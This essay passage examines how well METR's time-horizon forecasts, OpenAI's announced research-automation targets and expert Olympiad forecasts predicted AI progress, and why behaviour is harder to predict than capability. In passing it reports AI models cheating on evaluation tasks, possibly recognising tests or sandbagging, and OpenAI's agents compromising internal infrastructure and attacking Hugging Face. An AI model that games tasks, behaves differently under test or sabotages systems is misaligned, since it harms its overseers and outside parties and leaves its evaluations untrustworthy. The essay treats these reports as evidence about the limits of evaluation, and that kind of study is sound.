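METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This problem was foreseeable in November. By then, METR had estimated the longest horizon the tasks could measure, using a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.6 hours without seven tasks that seemed faulty. The forecast for April was therefore already near the limit, and a model that far exceeded the forecast would have been hard to measure.

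Scoring choices also affect the measured horizon. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated on a task, METR counted the attempt as a failure. Counting those attempts as successes and dropping the faulty tasks would have nearly doubled the model's horizon, to 5 hours 15 minutes. Dropping the faulty tasks alone raised GPT-5's result by the same proportion, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

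The conclusion about danger depended less on exact horizons. METR argued that people would still have to review and correct the agents' code. If that takes a tenth of the time writing it would have taken, the work can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the agents write. METR also expected agents to be less reliable in real work than in tests. OpenAI's data suggest this was still true after the six-month period. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

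OpenAI helped METR with the forecast. Its help included assurances that METR didn't verify and confidential information related to METR's assumptions. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Outsiders who extend the same trend without such information have less reason to assume that no jump is coming.

### Announced targets and expert forecasts

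According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. OpenAI defines an "intern" as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

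OpenAI's definition dates back to at least March, when Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the intern as handling tasks of a few days. But the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how often people may step in. An agent could therefore qualify whether it completes nearly all three-day tasks alone or only some of them with several corrections.

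The supporting data are also preliminary. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. It reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

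A target differs from a forecast because OpenAI can work towards it and also judges whether it has succeeded. Meeting the first deadline is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities and recent progress than of its ability to forecast. OpenAI could also miss the 2028 target for reasons unrelated to capability. In the same week as the announcement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

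Forecasts of Olympiad gold are easier to judge because the forecasters had no control over the result. In a public discussion in late 2021, Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences, gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal level by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

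Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it counts in Yudkowsky's favour. But Christiano had given it an 8% chance, and events with that probability happen about one time in twelve, so the result doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable. Both men thought the result unlikely, and neither forecast described the method that companies eventually used, which was RL on long reasoning.

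Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold-medal result, greatly underestimated progress despite knowing the field well. He has said that as a doctoral student in 2021 he predicted a score of 30% on the MATH problems by July 2025 and thought other forecasters were too optimistic. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model had already scored 94% on a sample of those problems in January 2025.

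### Predicting behaviour is a different problem

All these forecasts are about what models can do. A developer also needs to know what a model will tend to do, and RL can change that without any obvious change in ability. OpenAI could have forecast GPT-5.1's mathematics scores perfectly and still failed to predict the goblins, because they came from a faulty reward for personality.

A time horizon combines results from many tasks, so a few odd failures hardly affect it. In predicting behaviour, those odd cases may be the ones that matter. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that gave it a reason to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die, and the model never took the harmful action. If the true rate were one in ten, 30 runs would show no harmful action only 4% of the time. If it were one in a thousand, they would show none 97% of the time, yet a million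 similar situations in real use would produce about a thousand harmful actions.

The model may also have recognised these scenarios as tests, a problem OpenAI later had with GPT-6.2 Astra. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise METR's tasks as tests fairly easily. METR looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none, but it had reasoning text from only 81 runs and called its evidence weak.

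METR did not try to forecast general alignment, and it left out sabotage inside AI companies because it found the boundaries hard to define. It did warn that AI systems might sabotage activities at developers or other institutions even if they could not yet automate research or survive on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face. The horizon forecast did not cover such behaviour, so these events are not evidence against it. But a government or customer who read "low risk" as a prediction of good behaviour would have been badly misled.

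### Can any method predict a jump?

GPT-4o solved about one in eight problems on the 2024 AIME, and o1 solved about three in four. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement to a new training method, not to much more training compute. Forecasters could not have predicted this improvement from total computing power or from a curve fitted to earlier RL runs, since such a curve applies only if the method stays the same.

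METR's trend includes such jumps only after they happen. Over several years, they may average out into a steady rate, or they may change the rate itself. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The latest model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fell between the two trends and was statistically consistent with both, so its result did not establish which rate to use for the next model.

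Experts can at least give a probability for a jump without saying how it will happen, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. Better warning probably has to come from inside the companies. Q* was solving school mathematics problems about ten months before o1-preview, and someone who saw those results could have raised their estimate of a jump long before public benchmark scores rose. METR hopes to work with developers to detect breaks in the trend early. Insiders would still sometimes be surprised, as many OpenAI researchers were by the company's Olympiad result.
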